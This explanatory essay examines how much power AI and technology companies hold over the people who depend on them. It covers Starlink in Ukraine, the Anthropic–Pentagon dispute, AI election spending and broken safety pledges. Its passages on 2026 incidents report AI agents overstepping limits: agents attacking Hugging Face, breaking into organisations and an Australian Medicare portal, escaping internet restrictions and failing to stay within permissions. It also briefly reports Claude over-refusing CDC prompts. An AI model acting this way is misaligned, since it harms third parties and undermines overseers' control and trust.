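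Payroll records are more direct evidence. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their study of American workers and found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the gap was largely limited to young workers. This resembles the hiring freeze that Drago and Laine describe, and it affects the age group that votes least.

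Other researchers have found much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, and a hiring freeze would hardly affect their pay. The study also predates the AI agents that can now do hours of work without help. The American gap might partly reflect other changes in the industries that hire young graduates.

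National figures are also a poor guide to how much the AI companies need people. Anthropic takes in around $13 million a year per employee, while Amazon, with its warehouses and drivers, takes in closer to half a million. Employment across the economy could stay high for years while the companies that control the most capable AI depend on only a few thousand workers.

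## Cases in which firms used their control, and how governments answered

Companies that need few workers could still treat the public well. The best guide to whether they will is how companies have already acted when people depended on them. In each of the four recent cases below, a company withheld a service or set conditions on it. In the last case, the government punished the company.

| Case | What the company controlled | Alternative at the time | Who decided | What limited or reversed the decision |
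|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 | Internet access at the front | Nothing comparable | Elon Musk, according to Reuters; SpaceX disputes the report | Nothing at first; later, in part, a Pentagon contract |
| The prosecutor's email, 2025 | Email and office software | Another email provider, but no quick replacement for the whole court | The US government imposed sanctions; it is unclear who disconnected him | A move to other suppliers |
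| Cursor, 2026 | OpenAI's models inside a programming tool | Other developers' models | OpenAI | About 11 weeks' notice |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The terms on which the military could use Claude | Rival models | Anthropic set the terms; President Trump and his defense secretary ordered the ban | The courts, in part |

### Starlink in Ukraine

Russian hackers disabled many of Ukraine's satellite modems on the day Russia invaded in February 2022. Within days, Musk's company SpaceX began sending terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service. Ukrainian troops soon relied on them to fly drones and aim artillery, and no other network could have taken over at short notice. Even in 2025, Ukraine had about 50,000 Starlink terminals and fewer than 1,000 from the European company Eutelsat.

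In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas Ukraine was trying to retake, including Kherson. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order and reported that staff switched off at least 100 terminals. A Ukrainian military official said troops then failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav.

A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate but didn't identify any errors. Musk had written a few months earlier that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, however much he disagreed with policy there. But he acknowledges refusing a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He says the service had never been on there, so he only declined to extend it. That is less serious than cutting off troops during an offensive, but it still meant the head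 of one company was deciding where an army could communicate.

Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson that November. Public criticism gave some protection, but only against decisions that people knew about. In October 2022, Musk said SpaceX couldn't keep paying for Ukraine's service indefinitely, and he backed down within days when people objected. But the order that Reuters described went unreported for almost three years.

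In June 2023, the Pentagon agreed to buy Starlink service for Ukraine. The *New York Times* reported that the deal let the Pentagon decide where some of the terminals would work. This transferred part of Musk's power to the US government. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's Starlink service while pressing the country for a deal on its minerals. Musk denied the report.

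### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and genocide. In February 2025, the US government imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies generally can't provide services to people under such sanctions. In May, AP reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

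Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts could be accurate, since Khan could have lost his email while his colleagues kept theirs. Microsoft didn't say publicly whether it had disconnected him or the court had done so to protect everyone else's service. Either way, the pressure came from the US government, and it worked because the court used an American supplier.

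Khan could open a new email account in minutes, but the court needed much longer to replace the rest of Microsoft's office software. In October 2025, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would switch to openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. By Emerson's rule, the switch reduces Microsoft's power over the court, but it does much less to reduce American power over the court's staff. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the US also sanctioned, told *Le Monde* that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts.

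Other European institutions have moved away from Microsoft, though the Khan case doesn't explain all these decisions. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had been planning its move for years. Denmark's digital ministry announced in June 2025 that it would try other office software, when Danes were also alarmed by Trump's interest in Greenland.

In April 2025, Microsoft tried to reassure its European customers by promising to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A court challenge could give customers time to leave, but Microsoft would presumably have to obey the order if it lost.

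### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's decision to cut off the programming tool Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX bought Cursor shows that such a refusal does less harm when users have alternatives. Cursor's users had no say, but OpenAI's proposed date gave them about 11 weeks to switch to another developer's models within Cursor or to OpenAI's own tool, Codex.

Anthropic had done much the same in June 2025, when it cut most of another programming tool's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the tool, Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company had been given less than five days' notice. Another company bought Windsurf instead, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

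Neither decision seems to have done great harm, but they suggest that a business can lose access to a model it rents because of who owns the business, even if it has paid its bills and broken no rules. A non-discrimination duty like the one Narechania and Sitaraman propose would make such cutoffs harder. Without one, the main protection is being able to switch models quickly, and five days is very little time to do that.

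### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military had few complaints about Claude before its contract dispute with Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

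In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

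Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He said the department had many other vendors and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because Claude cannot easily be both too dangerous for the military to use and so important that the government must compel Anthropic to supply it.

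Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so if Hegseth had enforced this literally, Anthropic could have lost the computers that run Claude and a large group of customers.

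#### What each side says about control

The two sides disagree about how much control Anthropic had. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company in real time for an exception to either of the two restrictions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an earlier operation.

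Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found much of this unsupported. The government didn't dispute that Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and couldn't change a model or switch it off once the military had it. The two restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Amodei had also told the department that he didn't object to the earlier operation.

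Michael's worry makes more sense for future models. Anthropic trains each new version and could in principle train one to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The military tests models before using them, but a test might miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual situations. An innocent example occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

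Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the broader case for the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects when a supplier keeps control over how the military lawfully uses something the military can't do without. That is a reasonable concern for a government choosing a supplier, but it doesn't explain why other agencies had to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

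#### Two courts and two answers

The department had declared Anthropic a risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials were also discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

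The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the other law, which covers the security of federal supply chains. In April, it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to the company against having judges manage military technology during an armed conflict.

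On 25 September, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California case's conclusions. But it held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without bad motives, and that the department could reasonably fear changes to Claude's design. It also found that this designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from anything the company said, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates.

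As a result, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still use it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers had already told the California court that contractors could use Claude in work for other customers. This restriction is much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced.

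Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in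 three major cases since 2018.

#### Which side was stronger

The contract gave the government very little leverage, because it was worth at most $100 million a year and Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. The government had more leverage through its power over Anthropic's other customers and suppliers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and Anthropic estimated that all of them together would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

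Even so, Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and nine months later it listed on the stock market at around $2 trillion. Lin's order had blocked the most damaging measures since March, and she noted that Anthropic's success since then reflected this protection, so the outcome doesn't prove the company could have withstood the government alone. A smaller company that got most of its revenue from the military would probably have signed. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the courts would have let him force Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms.

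Anthropic was weaker in another respect, because its refusal couldn't stop the government from doing what the company objected to. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. OpenAI said the deal had comparable protections, while Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that part of it was "safety theater". Either way, Anthropic couldn't influence terms that a competitor had negotiated. Like any customer with a choice of suppliers, the government could avoid Anthropic's conditions by buying from another company. A company's refusal restrains a government only if the other suppliers refuse too, or if the law forbids what the government wants to do.

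### AI money in the 2026 elections

Companies can also try to influence who runs the government. In the US, committees known as super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They have to report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofit groups that work alongside them often don't have to name their donors. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and from Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Adding them up would count some money twice, because some of the donors helped to fund Leading the Future.

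| Donor or group | Amount | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million | About half to help Republicans in Texas | Democrats won nearly every statewide race there |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | $116 million | Mainly Republicans | Democrats won both chambers of Congress |
| Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund | More than $63 million, by its own count | Stricter regulation of AI | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
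| Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | At least $54 million | Light federal regulation | 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races undecided |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | Mainly Republicans | Democrats won both chambers of Congress |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its success rate of 85% is weak evidence that its money changed results. If, say, 38 of the 48 would have won anyway, the group won only three of the ten races in which its money could have mattered. A group can raise its success rate by backing likely winners, and it may do so deliberately, because legislators can be grateful for support they didn't need.

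The group's best-known victory was in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law. Miller and colleagues describe him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers". Yet Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice as much. The attacks may have caused his defeat, but not because the AI industry's opponents of regulation outspent its supporters.

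Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. NDTV Profit puts the figure at just over $4.1 million. Graham lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. The same committees also spent smaller sums on Republicans who lost in Montana and North Carolina.

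Voters were turning against the industry at the same time. NDTV Profit cites an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped decide several important races. Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on it and beat Republican incumbents. However, the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so AI does not fully explain these results.

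#### What the money can buy

The money may still have helped, because the candidates might have lost by more without it. Experiments are better evidence. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in a 2018 study and estimated that mail, phone calls, visits and advertising persuade almost nobody in general elections. Most voters in those elections follow their party. The effects were larger in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels and may know little about the candidates. Leading the Future seems to have reasoned similarly, since it spent $27.4 million on primaries, about half its total.

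Donors may also care more about access than about winning. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. Some offices learned that the attendees were donors, while others learned only that they lived in the district. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if they knew the attendees were donors. This doesn't show that the donors changed anyone's vote on a bill. That is much harder to prove because politicians often agree with their donors before they receive any money.

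Spending can also discourage politicians who never become targets. A legislator considering a strict AI law might see the $8 million spent against Bores and work on something else. Nobody can count the laws that legislators chose not to propose. But the 2026 results may embolden politicians instead. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas.

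Public First and Leading the Future partly offset each other, which gives some protection against either one. But AI investors and executives funded much of both, so someone who wants fewer data centres, or a share in the companies, can't count on help from either.

Musk has influence that doesn't depend on election results. On 30 September, Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel that will advise the Pentagon on future military technology. Musk is one of its leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026), and the leaders work under Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic. SpaceX sells to the Pentagon and, through xAI, competes with Anthropic. The nonprofit that runs the project says participants won't gain an advantage in winning contracts. Three watchdog groups have sued to open the panel's meetings and records,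 and in November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records. There is no evidence that Musk's donations bought him this position, and he might have got it through his expertise alone. But voters can't remove him from it, and they can't find out what he recommends while the meetings stay closed.

### When a company governed

The East India Company went much further than any of these firms. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It also came to control courts and an army. Its directors sat in London, but letters took months to arrive, so its officials in India made many decisions themselves. The people they ruled could only move away or rebel. When famine struck Bengal in 1769–70, the company went on collecting taxes while a large part of the population starved.

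Parliament was slow to act, partly because many members owned shares in the East India Company and, from 1767, the company paid the government £400,000 a year in return for keeping its Indian revenues. The government got its chance when the company ran short of money and asked for a loan. In 1773, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law that placed a governor-general over its territories. That law worked badly, and in 1783 the House of Commons voted to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament, but King George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject the bill. A law passed in 1784 gave government ministers power to supervise the company's rule.

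Parliament had taken 19 years to get that far. In 1813 Parliament ended most of the company's trading monopoly in India, and in 1833 it ended the company's remaining trade. But the company went on governing until 1858, after a rebellion that began among its own Indian soldiers. That was 93 years after it started collecting taxes in Bengal.

Unlike the East India Company, technology companies don't have armies or collect taxes, and modern legislatures can act faster than Parliament did then. But Parliament often intervened to protect British taxpayers, investors and rival merchants, who could put pressure on it. The people of Bengal had no vote in British elections, just as Ukrainian soldiers and most of the court's staff in The Hague can't vote for the US Congress.

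## Evidence on whether companies keep promises that cost them

People who can't vote on a company's decisions or easily leave it depend partly on its promises. AI companies have made many promises of restraint, but outsiders learn little from a promise until the company has to give something up to keep it. By late 2026, this had happened several times.

### OpenAI's board and its cap on profits

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a for-profit business in 2019 to raise money, it promised that the nonprofit's board would control the business for the benefit of humanity. It also capped investors' returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their investment, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

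Sam Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, and that he thought this was important. On 17 November the board fired him, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

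If the board had stood by its decision, OpenAI could have lost almost its entire staff. The directors had all the formal power they needed, but nobody outside the company could enforce the decision. The board also lacked the kind of support that the faculty gave Emerson's dean.

The crisis is weaker evidence about promises on safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about unsafe products or the pace of development. The directors also gave little explanation at the time, so many employees may simply have objected to a decision they didn't understand.

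In 2025, OpenAI's cap on investors' profits put up to $20 billion of funding at risk. The Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. In October, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and gave its nonprofit about 26% of the company.

Whether the public lost by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. If investors had put in $10 billion with an average cap of 20 times their investment, they could have taken out at most $200 billion. These figures are invented, and they leave out employees' shares and the nonprofit's right to extra stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

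| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Holding shares leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse off if AI makes the owners enormously rich, which is when the public would most need the money.

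The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected to the end of the cap, but they accepted it. They did protect the other promise, that the nonprofit would control the business. OpenAI proposed ending that control in December 2024 and dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the two officials. The conditions the officials set later, including the safety committee's power to hold back a model, also depended on their ability to take OpenAI to court.

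### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It kept a cheaper promise from the same policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter filters and security because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's researchers had found that an early version of such filters added about 24% to the cost of running a model.

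The promise to pause lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping Anthropic's training while its competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace.

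This is a reasonable safety argument, since one company's pause may achieve little if several others are close behind. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The lead among AI models now changes so often that a company that pauses only when it is well ahead may never have to pause. Anthropic could have lost its place among the top developers by keeping the original promise, and its customers and the public had no way to enforce it.

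In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their promises to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each said they would support a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that all of them could verify. None has offered to pause first, or explained what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a durable replacement.

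Companies have also gone back on promises about military work. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

Yet Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its AI, even though refusing could have cost it billions of dollars. Nobody could have forced Anthropic to keep them, because the customer wanted them gone. The refusal probably helped Anthropic's reputation with some customers and recruits, but it is still the best evidence that an AI company will sometimes keep a promise at great financial cost.

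### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work that no law required them to stop.

- In July, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked its systems, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
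- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly. It halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools, until it was confident in new safeguards.
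- Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it had permission to do.

The accidents seem to have caused most of this restraint. Anthropic paused even though it had dropped its promise to do so six months before. OpenAI's safety policy may have mattered more. The company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model at the highest level of risk, even during development. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in hacking, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI seems to have kept its promise here, although the pause came less than three weeks after the company traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

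The August pauses don't appear to have cost either company much. Both released new flagship models in September, and a two-week pause would use about a sixth of a three-month lead. Shelving GPT-6.1 was probably more expensive. But Zvi's *AI #195* lists its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the models available by 19 November, so OpenAI's customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a better model. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because a model that exceeds its permissions is hard to sell to businesses.

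Nobody outside OpenAI could have ordered these pauses or decided when they should end. Embedded evaluators might at least be able to tell the public whether a company had really paused. OpenAI promised in September to admit them, a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. It has begun to keep that promise, though Zvi's *AI #197* says only that it has allowed "at least some form" of embedded evaluator.

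### Scoring the companies

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as safety testing and security, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws in its systems. They looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, the average company 53%, and Apple 13%.

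The companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, which means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of such protection. The expense of strong security may explain some of the low scores, but companies also have good reasons to keep their defences secret, and some of the 11 mostly don't develop models.

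A high score is also hard to interpret, because a company might have done the same things without committing to them. The White House created no way to monitor the companies, so officials and the public could not easily tell if a company did nothing.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its experts could weight the indicators as they chose, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

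These grades measure companies against the experts' own standards, so a company could get a D without breaking any promise. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI. Companies score better on one indicator if they answer the institute's survey, and on another if they endorse a statement on superintelligence that it organised. Neither indicator is likely to explain an F, but small differences between companies probably don't mean much.

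### OpenAI's notice to Australia

A company that promises openness may find the promise hardest to keep when it has something embarrassing to report. In June 2025, OpenAI published a policy on telling other organisations about security flaws it found in their software, but the policy set no fixed timeline for doing so.

A year later, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using documents that the Australian government gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent had fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells.

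OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, in an email sent at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the deputy prime minister had met Altman about a week before the government received formal notice.

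OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Companies often react this way after a security breach, but the delay left the flaw open to other intruders. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it reported the breach when it could have said nothing, but the public depended entirely on its willingness to do so.

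OpenAI seems to have become more open since then. Kwon promised to give immediate notice of future breaches and to review tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By the time of the hearing, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It said the review was costing more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI took on this expense only after the attack on Hugging Face had exposed the problem.

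Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that reporting AI breaches was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it. Australia plans to pass such a law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a one-page set of voluntary promises. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the computing power that AI companies rent, didn't sign.

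The companies agreed to four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they set dates for these layers at a meeting with officials on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
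| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Have someone independent assess the controls | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditor's reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

So nine weeks after the signing, the companies' main joint product was a timetable. The dates improve on the commitments of 2023 because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, though they'll find it much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. Each auditor will report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings. The accord doesn't let the government penalise a company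 that misses a date or ignores its auditor.

The accord's signatories acknowledged that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued in an interview with The Economist in December 2026 that individual companies can no longer moderate AI by themselves and that governments need to step in. Hindustan Times reports that he said historians will be astonished by how much power Amodei, Altman and Musk hold. Business Today adds that he sees a culture of impunity among technology executives. Gates has experience of such power, since he ran Microsoft when the US government sued it over its treatment of Netscape.

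His judgement is an opinion, but it fits the record on pausing quite well. When Anthropic dropped its promise, it gave almost the same reason, that one company can't usefully stop while its rivals carry on. His judgement fits less well with Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because the company held out alone even though the Pentagon could turn to a competitor.

### Promises to people who can't leave

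Almost all these promises are about making AI safe. A company could keep every one of them and still double its prices, close accounts without explanation or make it harder for customers to take their data elsewhere. Prices, access and the difficulty of switching don't appear among the 30 questions Wang and colleagues asked, the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators or the four layers of the White House accord.

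A good record on safety is a poor guide to how a company would treat people who depend on it. Companies have a commercial reason to make their products safe, because few customers want an agent that might break into someone else's computers. But a company can also profit from raising prices on customers for as long as they can't leave.

AI companies have made few promises about this, and most are vague or untested. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but it didn't say how to recognise them. Microsoft hasn't yet had to show that it would fight an order to suspend its European cloud services. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman called in late 2026 for standards to keep people in control of the future, but that call doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular treatment of its customers.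 Musk gave a much more specific assurance in March 2025, that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, but if Reuters' report is right, he had already ordered some of them switched off in 2022.

Older cases elsewhere in the technology industry offer better tests. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, WhatsApp's founders assured users that their privacy wouldn't suffer, and Facebook told European officials that it couldn't reliably match accounts on the two services. In 2016, when WhatsApp had more than a billion users, it announced that it would share their phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information, but the fine was less than 1% of the agreed purchase price, and the purchase stood. Users could refuse to let Facebook use the data for advertising, but only for a limited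 time, and leaving WhatsApp meant losing touch with people who stayed.

Unity, whose software many studios use to build video games, promised in 2019 that studios could keep the terms that came with the version they were using. It later removed that promise, and in September 2023 it announced a fee of up to 20 cents each time someone installed a successful game, including games already on sale. Studios couldn't easily rebuild those games with other software, but they could choose another supplier for their next game, and many publicly threatened to. Within ten days Unity exempted games made with existing versions, and a year later it scrapped the fee. The studios got most of the old promise back because Unity still needed their future business.

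## Evidence on whether courts and regulators can restrain these firms

A company that needs its customers less than Unity did may treat them fairly only if a court or regulator forces it to. American governments have been trying to make the owners of large networks treat customers fairly since the 1880s. They have had some successes, but most took many years, and AI markets can change a great deal in that time.

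### Railways

In 1886, the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't regulate what railways charged for journeys across state lines. Congress responded the next year with the Interstate Commerce Act, which required railways to publish their rates, keep them reasonable and stop giving secret discounts to favoured customers. Railways also generally couldn't charge more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line, which had been a common way to exploit towns with only one railway. The Act created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints.

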